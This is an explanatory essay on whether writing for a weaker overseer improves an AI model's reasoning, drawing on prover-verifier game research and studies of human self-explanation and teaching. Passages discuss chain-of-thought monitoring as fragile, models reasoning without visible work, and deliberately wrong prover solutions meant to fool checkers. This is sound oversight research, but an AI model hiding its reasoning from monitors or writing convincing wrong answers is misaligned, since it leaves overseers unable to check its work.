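# Does explaining to a weaker overseer improve a stronger model's own reasoning?

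## What would count as an improvement in the explainer's own reasoning?

People often understand a subject better after teaching it to someone who knows less. Psychologists call this the protégé effect, and programmers rely on something like it when they find a bug by describing their code aloud to a rubber duck. AI researchers want capable systems to set out their reasoning so that a weaker system, or a person, can check it. It is much less clear whether doing this also makes the capable system reason better. Here, the explainer is the person or model that gives the explanation, and the weaker overseer is the person or model that checks, follows or learns from the explainer's work but is worse at solving such problems alone.

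OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes this problem: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? At the start of the experiment, a large model answered in two lines: Shawna is 3² = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45. Researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model, built with roughly a thousandth of the computing power, could verify. The technical paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), assumes a checker that could not produce a solution by itself. After five rounds, the large model still answered 45, but it began with Aliya's age, stated that Shawna is three times as old, and multiplied 3 by 3 before turning to the father.

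The later solution is easier to check. The early one never mentions Aliya, and its 3² works only because her age happens to equal the multiplier. Had Aliya been 4, the right calculation would have been 3 × 4 = 12, and squaring either number would have given the wrong answer. A reader cannot tell from the two lines whether the model used the right relation or one that happened to give the right answer. But the model's answer was correct both before and after the training, so this example shows that the work became clearer, not whether the reasoning improved.

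### How the models work, and why anyone wants them checked

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one fragment at a time. Its chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text can affect the answer because each new fragment depends on everything already written. For example, a model that has written "Shawna is 9" can use the 9 in its next step. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) notes that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" draws out such intermediate steps and substantially improves performance on hard problems.

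Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In its correctness-only form, the model earns a reward only for a right final answer, regardless of its steps. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, but with an additional reward for formatting. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts earn a 1 and the rest a 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

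A reward for right answers does not favour readable work. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the DeepSeek paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that every fragment of a successful attempt is rewarded, including dead ends. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone, its solutions grew longer, worked each question in several ways and became largely unintelligible late in training, though the answers were still right. OpenAI found that human evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimized ones. The solutions had become less legible, meaning harder for a given reader to follow and judge correctly. Legibility depends on the reader, so a proof may be legible to a mathematician but to no one else.

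Developers care about this because they expect to supervise systems that outperform them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable oversight techniques, which may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. These techniques are still mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories do read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, a method that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. These discussions usually present legibility as a trade-off against accuracy. If writing for a weaker reader also made the writer more accurate, that trade-off would shrink or disappear.

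### Four ways an overseer can raise accuracy

If a model works with a weaker overseer and more of the final answers are right than before, at least four things could have happened.

The explainer and overseer may score higher as a pair because the overseer caught an error that someone then fixed. In one of the deliberately wrong solutions that OpenAI published, the model multiplies 5 by 9, gets 36, and gives this as the father's age. An overseer who spots the mistake can send the solution back, and the pair's score goes up even though the explainer reasoned no better than it would have without an overseer.

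Or the overseer may have helped to choose among several finished answers. Selection can raise accuracy even without an overseer. Taking the most common answer from a batch of attempts by DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7% without changing the model. *Debate or Vote* (2025) examines experiments in which several models discuss a problem, and attributes most of the gains to majority voting. For a small Qwen model, voting over independent answers raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% before any discussion.

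Writing for the overseer may also change the explainer's reasoning as it is produced. A model that must say why it multiplies 3 by 3 has to state Aliya's age and the multiplier separately, and its next step then builds on a sound line. If this happens, the first draft is better before anyone reads it. But this requires the model to use the written text to work out the answer. If it solves the problem internally and then writes a tidy explanation, the explanation comes too late to improve its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues observe that a legible solution lets a reader verify the result however the model arrived at it.

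That condition may hold less often in future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better text prediction in the underlying model and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra model. When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, requiring it to write clearly can affect less of that reasoning.

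Finally, developers can train the explainer by using the overseer's reactions as rewards. This changes the model's weights (its internal settings), so the effect lasts after the overseer is gone. One example is prover-verifier games, in which a strong model writes solutions and a weaker one learns to tell which are correct.

Only writing for a reader and training on a reader's reactions improve the explainer's own reasoning. Correction and selection improve what the pair delivers, which may be all a user wants, but those gains are evidence about the overseer or the voting rule. These categories can overlap. If a corrected error goes into the next round of training data, the correction becomes training, and a person whose listener spots a mistake will usually remember it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes research that uses oversight to produce training signals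 from cases where a person decides whether to accept a finished answer. In those cases, a simple yes or no cannot improve the explainer's reasoning on the problem unless the prospect of that verdict had already changed how the explainer worked.

### What a fair comparison needs

The most direct evidence is solo accuracy, which is how often the explainer is right when it works without the overseer. Researchers have to measure it both before and after the sessions with the overseer, because results obtained with a partner can move in the opposite direction from solo accuracy. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to AI tutors in mathematics. With a standard chatbot interface, the students' practice grades were 48% better than those of students without access. When the chatbot was later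 taken away, the same students did 17% worse than classmates who had never had it. These students were receiving help, not giving explanations, but the same problem applies to any pair, because only a test taken alone separates what the explainer can now do from what the partner supplied.

Explaining also takes extra computation, which by itself raises accuracy. A fair test therefore gives the explainer the same amount of computation without the overseer. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran this control on 23 small models. A single answer was right 80.4% of the time on average. Three copies of a model discussing the problem over three rounds reached 84.4%, but a vote among nine independent answers reached 84.8%, so the gain was not evidence that discussion helped. The comparison still favored discussion, which used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text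 a model reads and writes) because the copies kept rereading what the others wrote.

A study should also test the explainer with no listener, because the benefit may come from going over the work again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, came close to this test with teams of ten copies of one small model on hard arithmetic problems. A single pass by one copy gave 25.6% accuracy. Teams whose members read each other's reasoning and revised reached 58.8%, teams whose members revised alone reached 61.0%, and teams whose members read reasoning about unrelated problems reached 63.2%. Without the last two conditions, the 33-point gain from the first could have been credited to discussion. The unrelated text was coherent arithmetic and may have carried some useful patterns, and all three team figures include a vote. Still, reading relevant reasoning from others added nothing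 measurable to revision.

The partners in both of these experiments were equals, so the experiments don't test whether a *weaker* overseer helps more. If explaining to an equal works just as well, the benefit comes from having an audience and doesn't depend on the audience being weaker. Kirchner and colleagues did vary the checker's size. When they trained the explainer against a checker as large as itself, its accuracy was strong but its legibility was poor, so in that setting a weak checker mattered more for readability than for accuracy. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings explain part of the result.

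The remaining comparison is with correctness-only training. When developers train a model to satisfy a checker, they commonly reward it for being right as well as for being convincing, which requires knowing the answers. Training on those answers without a checker would have produced some of the improvement. The invented figures below show how much the measured improvement can depend on the choice of comparison. In this example, the explainer has a solo accuracy of 70% after training with a weaker overseer, and all the trained alternatives received the same amount of computation.

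| Compared with | Solo accuracy of the comparison | Apparent effect of the weaker overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 60% | Gain of 10 points |
| A model trained to explain to nobody | 67% | Gain of 3 points |
| A model trained to explain to an equal | 70% | No effect |
| A model trained for correctness only | 80% | Loss of 10 points |

The explainer's 70% is the same in every row. Suppose also that the pair scores 78% when the overseer stays and someone fixes the errors it catches. Compared with the original 60%, that would look like a gain of 18 points, but 8 of them would disappear if the overseer were removed.

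In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) measured a small model's accuracy on school mathematics at 9.6% before training, 22.3% after training against a weaker checker and 57.0% after training for correctness only. Training against the checker more than doubled the model's starting accuracy but left it almost 35 points behind the correctness-only model. Comparison with the starting model is enough to show whether such training can accompany better reasoning at all. A developer choosing between two ways of using the same computation needs the comparison with the correctness-only model, and a claim that the overseer *caused* the improvement must also hold up in that comparison.

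A right answer is an imperfect sign of good reasoning, as the 3² in the Shawna problem suggests. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on final answers improves reasoning or only helps a model find, in fewer tries, answers it could already reach. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026) evaluates the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and concludes that such training can extend the range of problems a model can reason through. Accuracy remains the most widely available measure, but a gain in accuracy is more convincing when someone has also examined the steps.

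### Lasting learning and performance in the moment

Psychologists have long distinguished learning, a relatively permanent change in what someone understands or can do, from performance, what an observer sees during practice. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on motor and verbal skills, finds that some conditions improve performance during practice but harm learning, and others do the reverse. Researchers therefore use different kinds of tests, as *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* explains. A test straight after practice may pick up a temporary effect. A retention test, usually hours or days later, lets temporary effects fade first, and a transfer test asks the learner to use the skill in a new situation.

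Studies of people who explain or teach mostly look for learning, by testing the explainer alone on the material later. In some experiments on language models, researchers only change the prompt, for example by asking the model to write for a beginner. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any benefit is limited to the current problem and ends with the conversation. In other experiments, researchers train the model and then test it on problems it has not seen, which is much closer to what psychologists call learning. Finding no effect of prompting therefore does not contradict a finding that students remember more after teaching, and a better answer under a "teach this" prompt does not show that the model has learned anything. For a model, the closest equivalent of a retention test is a new session with no overseer and no record of the earlier exchange. A transfer test would also need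 a different kind of problem, and Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested only on school mathematics.

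## Do people learn more when they explain or teach?

Students who explain material to themselves, or who prepare and teach it, usually score higher on a later individual test than students who only study it. The benefit is moderate on average but varies widely. Some experiments found no benefit, and in a few, the students who explained did worse.

### Explaining to oneself

The research grew out of a small study of physics students. In *Self-explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight college students read an introductory text and then say what they understood as they went through three worked examples. Worked examples tend to list the steps without the reasons. The four students who did best on the end-of-chapter problems averaged 82% and had produced about 15 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had produced about 3 per example.

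*Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations* (Chi and Bassok, 1988) describes a weaker student who tried to find the mass of a block by rearranging the equation "force equals mass times acceleration". But the force in that law is the sum of all the forces on the block, including gravity, and the problem did not list them, so a student had to work out what they were. The better solvers tied the steps of an example to principles of this kind. They also judged more accurately whether they had understood a step, and when they noticed that they hadn't, they usually began to explain it.

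None of this proves that explaining caused their success, because students who already understand more may have more to say. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) therefore compared students who were prompted to explain with students who were not. Fourteen eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage on the circulation of the blood, one sentence to a page, and said what each sentence meant. At 22 points the experimenter also asked what a part of the system was for. Ten other students read the passage twice without prompts.

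Both groups answered questions before and after reading. The prompted students improved by 32 percentage points and the others by 22. On the hardest questions, which required inferences beyond what the passage stated, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One such question was why a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart would make the body's oxygen supply less efficient. By the end, 8 of the 14 prompted students had a correct picture of the whole circulation, compared with 2 of the 9 unprompted students who had not started with one.

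The researchers had meant the second reading to even out the study time, but the prompted students still spent 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the others 1 hour 6 minutes. Some of the difference in learning may therefore come from an extra hour with the material, much as a model's accuracy may rise because it has used more computation.

### How large the benefit is

*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis that Bisra and colleagues first published in 2018. It pools the results of 69 comparisons between people prompted to explain material to themselves and people who were not prompted. The average effect size was g = 0.55.

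This number is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the unprompted students average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.55 would put the prompted students' average at about 68. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical unprompted student would move up to about the 71st percentile of that group. The two groups would still overlap a great deal, so a randomly chosen student who had explained would outscore a randomly chosen student from the unprompted group only about 65% of the time.

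Some of this benefit comes from simply having an explanation. Students who self-explained were 0.67 standard deviations ahead of students who received no additional explanation, but only 0.35 ahead of students who received one from a teacher or the teaching materials. These figures come from different sets of experiments, so they can only be compared roughly. Still, producing an explanation seems to help more than receiving one.

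Some of the measured benefit of self-explanation may come from extra study time. The average effect was 0.72 in experiments where self-explainers spent longer on the task and 0.41 where both groups took about the same time. The difference could be due to chance, and most experiments did not report times for each group, but 0.41 is the better guide to how much explaining helps someone with a fixed number of hours. McEldoon and colleagues (2013) gave a comparison group of schoolchildren extra mathematics problems in place of explaining, and those children did about as well as the ones who explained.

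The effect also depends on the kind of explanation. According to the summary in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), the average effect was 0.87 when the prompt asked students to define or elaborate a concept and 0.42 when it asked them to justify a decision. It was 0.19 when they explained their own planning or performance, though only three experiments tested that, and 0.24 in two experiments where they picked an explanation from a list. In a later online experiment by Bisra with 126 people, those who received general prompts gave better short answers on a comprehension test than those who received prompts about specific content or no prompts. A general prompt lets readers explain whatever they haven't understood, which a specific prompt may not cover.

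### What each part of teaching adds

People who teach usually expect to teach, prepare, explain the material and answer questions. Any of these could produce the learning benefit. Fiorella's *Learning by Teaching* (2023) reviews experiments that try to separate their effects.

Expecting to teach can help people learn even if they never give the lesson. Nestojko and colleagues (2014) told some college students that they would teach a passage and others that they would be tested on it, then tested everyone. The students who had expected to teach recalled more of the passage, organised it better, and did better on questions about its main points. Presumably they had read it looking for a structure they could pass on.

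Fiorella and Mayer (2013) used a short lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in a siren's pitch as it passes. Some students studied for a test. Others prepared to teach, and some of those then recorded a video lecture for an imaginary student who knew nothing about the subject. On an immediate comprehension test, the students who had only prepared to teach scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than those who had studied for a test, and those who had also taught scored 0.82 higher. In a second experiment with a delayed test, the students who had taught were 0.79 standard deviations ahead, but those who had only prepared had no reliable advantage.

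In 2014 the same researchers separately varied whether students expected to teach and whether they taught. On a delayed test, students who expected to teach and then did were 0.56 ahead of students who restudied the lesson. Teaching helped more when students had expected it. Several later experiments did not reproduce this difference. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, suspect that most of those experiments had too few participants to detect it.

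Kobayashi's meta-analysis of 28 studies, *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching*, found an average benefit of 0.35 from preparing to teach and 0.56 from preparing and then teaching. Both benefits lasted beyond an immediate test. Kobayashi (2024) analyzed 39 studies and found an average benefit from teaching of only 0.27 across all students, whether or not they had expected to teach, but 0.48 among those who had expected to. Students who find out only after studying that they must teach therefore seem to gain much less.

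This distinction matters when testing a model. Telling it before it starts that a beginner will read its solution resembles expecting to teach. Asking it to explain an answer it has already given resembles a surprise request to teach, which helps people less. Kobayashi found that students gained more from preparing to teach when they anticipated what a learner might fail to understand.

Making teaching materials has a smaller effect. *Do students learn what they teach when generating teaching materials for others?* (Ribosa and Duran, 2022) combined 62 comparisons from 23 articles and found an average effect size of 0.17. Students who made videos or visual materials gained considerably more than students who wrote texts. Making materials had a clear advantage over alternatives that researchers did not expect to help much, but not over study methods already known to work.

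The table converts these averages into the position that a middle-ranking student of the comparison group would reach, again assuming a bell curve.

| What the students did | Source | Average effect | New percentile (from 50th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained to themselves | Bisra | 0.55 | 71st |
| Prepared to teach | *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching* | 0.35 | 64th |
| Prepared, then taught | *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching* | 0.56 | 71st |
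| Taught, having expected to | Kobayashi | 0.48 | 68th |
| Taught, whether or not they had expected to | Kobayashi | 0.27 | 61st |
| Made teaching materials | Ribosa and Duran | 0.17 | 57th |

The rows come from different experiments with different comparison groups, so comparing them doesn't show which methods work better. Answering a learner's questions may help the teacher learn more, but Fiorella notes that surprisingly few experiments have compared teaching with and without such questions.

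### Why explaining might help

One reason is that texts leave out information that an explainer has to supply. In the physics study, the textbook gave only 50–60% of the rules that students needed for the problems. In the circulation study, the passage said the septum divides the heart into two sides, one pumping blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. A student explained that the septum is like a wall, "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". The passage had not mentioned mixing, but a reader needs that idea to see why a hole in the septum would be a problem.

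When people explain, they also connect new material to what they already know. Chi and colleagues found that about 30% of the students' explanations combined the sentence on the page with common sense or background knowledge, and 41% combined it with earlier sentences. Among the students who explained most, a third of the links between sentences connected different topics, such as the structure of the heart and the blood vessels, compared with a seventh among the students who explained least.

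A third benefit is that people may discover they were wrong. One boy in the circulation study believed that blood went from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. Then he read that blood with fresh oxygen returns to the heart. Explaining that sentence in his own words led him to correct his belief immediately. He said that the blood has to go back to the heart before it goes anywhere else.

If explaining exposes gaps in understanding, it should help most while there is still time to fill them. Lachner and colleagues describe an experiment in which students taught either between two study periods or after both. Those who taught in between learned more, which the researchers attributed to students monitoring their own understanding more closely.

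The remaining, simpler explanation is that a person who teaches without notes has to recall the material, and recalling something makes it easier to recall again. If that accounts for the whole benefit, a student could do just as well by closing the book and writing down everything they remember.

### Is teaching only a form of recall?

Koh, Lee and Lim (2018) tested this possibility with the Doppler lesson in *The learning benefits of teaching*. All the students studied the lesson expecting to teach it. One group then taught it on video from memory, a second taught it by reading out a finished script, a third wrote down what they could recall, and a fourth did unrelated arithmetic.

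On a later comprehension test, the students who had taught from memory scored 0.84 standard deviations higher than the arithmetic group, and those who had only written down what they recalled scored 0.91 higher. These two groups did not differ reliably from each other. Both outscored the students who had taught from the script, by 0.58 and 0.65 standard deviations respectively. Koh and colleagues concluded that the benefit of teaching may come from recalling the material.

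The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Students who read a script aloud don't have to recall the lesson or compose an explanation. They don't choose examples or fill gaps, and they have little chance to notice what they haven't understood. Because the experiment removed recall and explanation together, we can't tell which one accounts for the result. A clearer test would have students write their own explanation with the lesson in front of them.

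Some experiments come closer to separating the effect of teaching from the effect of recall. Hoogerheide and colleagues let students consult the material while they taught others how to find faults in electrical circuits, and those students still learned more than students who restudied. But three further experiments with the same material and similar students did not reproduce the result. Jacob and colleagues (2020) compared teaching directly with recall. The two worked equally well with an easy text, but with a difficult text on immunology, students who taught scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on questions that required them to apply what they had learned. Ribosa and Duran, however, found that students learned more from making teaching materials when they could not look at the source, as expected if teaching helps by making students recall the material.

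The circulation study is also evidence that recall is not the only reason explaining helps. Students had each sentence in front of them while they explained it, and they could look back at the passage during the final test. They did not need to memorise much, yet the prompted group improved more, including on questions whose answers were not in the text. Recall probably accounts for part of what people gain from teaching without notes, but not for what they gain from explaining a page they can see.

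A language model that has a problem and its source material in its input can consult both at every step, so it doesn't need to recall them. Recall has a lasting benefit for people because it changes their memory. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a model could get a comparable benefit only if developers trained it on the explanations it had written.

Recall might still help a model solve a problem if the solution depends on a fact from its training that the problem doesn't mention, and the model writes that fact down. Filling gaps, connecting ideas and noticing contradictions are more promising, because people do all three while looking at the material. But each requires the explanation to add something to the source, which a model doesn't do if it only rewords the source in simpler language.

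### When explaining does not help

People also often repeat or summarise material when they explain it, adding few inferences. Roscoe and Chi call this knowledge-telling, and contrast it with knowledge-building, in which explainers check their own understanding and use what they know to go beyond the text. For example, a student who says that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs may only be repeating a passage, but working out why that blood must stay separate from the blood returning from the lungs builds on it.

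In a 2008 experiment, Roscoe and Chi had university students study a text about the human eye. Some explained it to themselves and others taught it in a video. The self-explainers scored 1.64 standard deviations higher on comprehension, a very large difference, and did more knowledge-building and checking. But the comparison was uneven. As Lachner and colleagues point out, the self-explainers explained while they were reading and the teachers only afterwards. The teachers also didn't know while reading that they would have to teach.

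The benefit also depends on what students think an explanation is. Fukaya (2013) found that preparing to teach helped only students who thought a good explanation should connect the material to existing knowledge, not those who saw explaining as summarising. Support can help students give the more useful kind of explanation. Fiorella and Kuhlmann (2020) asked some students to draw while they explained how the respiratory system works. Their explanations went further beyond the lesson than those of students who explained without drawing, and a week later they scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on questions that applied the material to new situations.

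Restudying a lesson can work better than explaining or teaching it. Wassenburg and colleagues (2020) used a lesson on the Doppler effect, as Fiorella and Mayer had, but got the opposite result. Students who restudied scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on comprehension than those who taught on video. On transfer questions, they scored 0.65 higher than the video teachers and 0.74 higher than students who explained to themselves. Lachner and colleagues think this is probably because the students knew too little about the subject to explain it well.

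Whether teaching appears to help can also depend on the test. Waldeyer and colleagues (2020) compared students who restudied a lecture on social norms with students who taught it. Those who restudied remembered more of the lecture, by 0.70 standard deviations, but those who taught understood it better, by 0.54. A single score combining memory and understanding could have hidden both effects.

Teaching others has improved people's understanding more readily than their skills. Experiments on assembling circuits, shooting basketball free throws and putting golf balls found no benefit, and later experiments could not reproduce the one positive result on finding faults in circuits. The stronger results for people come mostly from understanding passages, while much of what researchers ask language models to do, such as solving a mathematics problem step by step, lies somewhere between that and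 a skill.

Teaching in writing has also helped less than teaching aloud in several experiments. In one, on how combustion engines work, students who explained aloud did 0.67 standard deviations better at applying what they had learned than students who explained in writing. Researchers suspect that writing is slower and more effortful for students, or that it gives them less sense of talking to someone. Language models may not share this disadvantage, even though they explain in writing.

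About a quarter of the students' explanations in the physics and circulation studies were wrong, and this did not seem to hurt their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation may even help, because it commits the reader to a claim that a later sentence can contradict. But this depends on a reliable text that supplies the correction. An explainer working on a new problem has no such text, so a wrong explanation may go uncorrected.

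Explaining can also lead people to overgeneralize. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), people learned to sort items into categories where an obvious pattern fitted most of the items but not all. Those asked to explain why each item belonged to its category learned less well than those who did not explain, because explaining led them to look for a broad rule, which they kept applying to the exceptions. When a pattern has no exceptions, looking for a broad rule helps people find it. It can mislead them when a neat explanation fits the cases at hand for the wrong reason, as a rule about squaring would in the Shawna problem.

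## Does it help to explain to a listener who knows less or says nothing?

Having to explain each step often helps people solve problems that can be worked through in steps, even if nobody answers. A listener who can respond seems to help more, but a silent stranger can make things worse. It is harder to tell whether the listener needs to know less than the explainer, because most of the experiments compare a listener with no listener, or a live listener with a recording.

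### The rubber duck

Andrew Hunt and David Thomas popularised rubber-duck debugging in *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999). They advise a programmer who can't find a fault to explain the code to someone else, step by step. The other person only has to look at the screen and nod, like a rubber duck bobbing in a bath. Many programmers now explain their code to an actual rubber duck instead.

Suppose a program should average a pupil's test scores after leaving out the lowest. Its three lines add up all the scores, subtract the lowest, and divide by the number of scores. For scores of 60, 80 and 100 it should give 90, but it gives 60. The programmer has read the lines several times and each looks right. The programmer then tells the duck what the program should do, followed by what each line does to these scores. The first line gives 240. The second subtracts 60, leaving 180, which is the total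 of two scores. The third divides by the number of scores, which is three. Having just said that the total covers two scores, the programmer is likely to notice that dividing by three is wrong.

The duck only gives the programmer a reason to slow down. To find the fault, the programmer has to work out what number "the number of scores" is and compare it with something said a moment earlier. Someone who just read the lines aloud could miss the fault again, just as students can repeat a passage without adding anything to it. A colleague could do more by asking which scores the program counts, or by finding the fault independently, as code reviewers do.

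The evidence for the method is mainly programmers' own accounts, which are weak evidence because programmers probably report the bugs they found while talking to a rubber duck more often than the times it didn't help. They might also have found those bugs by rereading the code in silence for the same number of minutes. Psychologists have compared talking with working in silence for decades, but they used puzzles rather than code.

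### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists who study problem solving often ask people to talk while they work. This is a good way to observe thinking only if talking doesn't change it. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon argued that talking changes thinking only when the instructions make people put into words something they would not otherwise have paid attention to.

For example, someone who works out 24 × 15 while thinking aloud might say "240, half of that is 120, so 360". Those numbers were already in the person's mind. To explain the calculation, they would have to add that 15 is 10 plus half of 10, which is why they halved 240. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, describe how Ericsson and Simon later distinguished three kinds of speech: voicing thoughts that are already in words, translating other thoughts (such as a mental picture)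 into words, and giving reasons. In Ericsson and Simon's view, only giving reasons forces people to think differently.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this view in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, which Double and Birney (2019) summarise in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. Saying their thoughts aloud did not measurably change how well people performed, but they performed better when researchers also asked for explanations. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but a later study, *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), had a similar result for thinking aloud. Its 201 participants answered questions designed to tempt them into a wrong answer, and those who thought aloud did about as well as a comparison group.

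Double and Birney describe one exception. In an experiment, older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. Younger adults did not benefit, and thinking aloud made no difference to mental multiplication or two other tasks. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this.

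If debugging works the same way, a programmer gains little from thinking aloud to a rubber duck and more from having to explain why each line is there. The comparison only partly applies to language models, because a model can gain just from writing down its steps, whereas a person who thinks aloud mostly reports thinking that would have happened anyway. To find out whether explaining helps further, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary chain of thought as well as with an immediate answer.

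### When talking gets in the way

In what psychologists call an insight problem, the solver's first way of looking at the problem doesn't produce the answer, which tends to come suddenly when they see the problem differently. For example, a ship's porthole is 4 metres above the sea at noon, and the tide rises a metre an hour. When does the water reach the porthole? It never does, because the ship rises with the tide, but the obvious calculation gives four o'clock.

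Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, suspected that talking makes it harder to solve problems that require a new way of seeing them. People can describe the steps they are working through, but not the search through memory that produces the new view, so having to talk might keep their attention on the steps.

In the first experiment, the researchers interrupted students two minutes into each problem. Some spent the next minute and a half writing down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%, even though the writers had spent more time thinking about them. In a second experiment the figures were 37% and 48%. Students who were not interrupted solved 51%, so the break itself does not explain why the crossword group did better than the writers.

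Some of the difference appeared before the interruption. Schooler and colleagues suggest that students may have worked differently because they knew they would have to report their strategies. The early difference was too small to be reliable by itself, but it raises the possibility that expecting to explain can hurt problem solving, even though expecting to teach usually helps people learn from a text.

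In two further experiments, thinking aloud reduced students' success on insight problems, by 35 percentage points in one comparison, but made almost no difference on problems they could solve by ordinary logical steps. The researchers then warned other students that some problems would need a new approach and that they might be stuck on a wrong one. Among these students, thinking aloud lowered success by 22 points on insight problems and 29 points on the others. Schooler and colleagues concluded that the harm depends more on how people approach a problem than on the problem itself.

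Later experiments produced conflicting results. Fleck and Weisberg (2004) found that thinking aloud had no effect on a classic insight problem, and Weisberg (2006) found no effect on three. Gilhooly and colleagues gave 80 students 32 problems. Half were insight problems, and each half was split equally between verbal and spatial problems. In one spatial problem, students had to make a triangle of coins point the other way by moving only three coins.

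Thinking aloud didn't harm insight in particular. Students who talked did worse on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. Few of these differences were individually reliable, but the pattern suggests another explanation for the 1993 results. At least two of the three insight problems in Schooler and colleagues' later experiments were spatial, while the other problems were mostly verbal. Talking may have made it harder to picture the coins, with little effect on insight itself.

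Fleck and Weisberg also argued that the students in the 1993 experiments had little practice thinking aloud and may have slipped into justifying their attempts. If so, some of the harm came from explaining, which had helped people in the meta-analysis.

Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, found that talking while working made students much less likely to solve one puzzle and much more likely to solve another. They gave each of 120 students one of the two puzzles. The first showed a deer made of five lines, and students had to move one line so that the deer looked in another direction. Of those who worked silently, 57% solved it, compared with 13% of those who talked. The other puzzle was a sum in which letters stood for numbers, and talking raised the success rate from 30% to 80%.

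The instructions asked students to explain their procedure as well as think aloud, so the improvement on the sum fits the meta-analysis. But the deer problem is spatial and requires insight, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these two features made talking harmful.

Explaining therefore seems most useful when the solver can put the steps into words, as in the averaging program. It is riskier when the solver has to picture something, or when the first approach is wrong. Ericsson and Simon suggested that people who talk may reread the problem aloud more often, which could strengthen their first interpretation of it. Likewise, a programmer convinced that the fault is in one part of the program could explain that part clearly to the duck and never look at the rest.

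### Finding out what one doesn't understand

Explaining can also show people that they understand less than they thought. Most people know that pulling the slider closes a zip. To explain how the zip works, they have to say what the slider does to the teeth, and may then realise they don't know.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil measured it. People first used a seven-point scale to rate their understanding of how 48 things worked, including zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, by about half a standard deviation in the two studies for which later researchers calculated the difference. Participants also answered a question about how each item worked,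 read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves once more.

*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not how well they could explain everyday things. A capable explainer may therefore find the most gaps in their understanding when they explain the subject they know best.

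The illusion is much weaker, or absent, for facts and simple procedures. People can usually judge whether they know how to bake a cake, because they know the steps and when they have finished. An explanation of how a device works has no obvious end. Explaining may therefore reveal fewer gaps in a routine calculation than in an account of why the method works.

The kind of explanation also matters. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes a summary of experiments by Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues on political policies. When people had to explain in detail how a policy would work, they became less sure that they understood it and their views became more moderate. Listing their reasons for favouring a policy had neither effect. Someone can give reasons for a conclusion without checking how one step leads to the next, so an overseer who only asks why an answer is right may not expose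 a gap in the reasoning.

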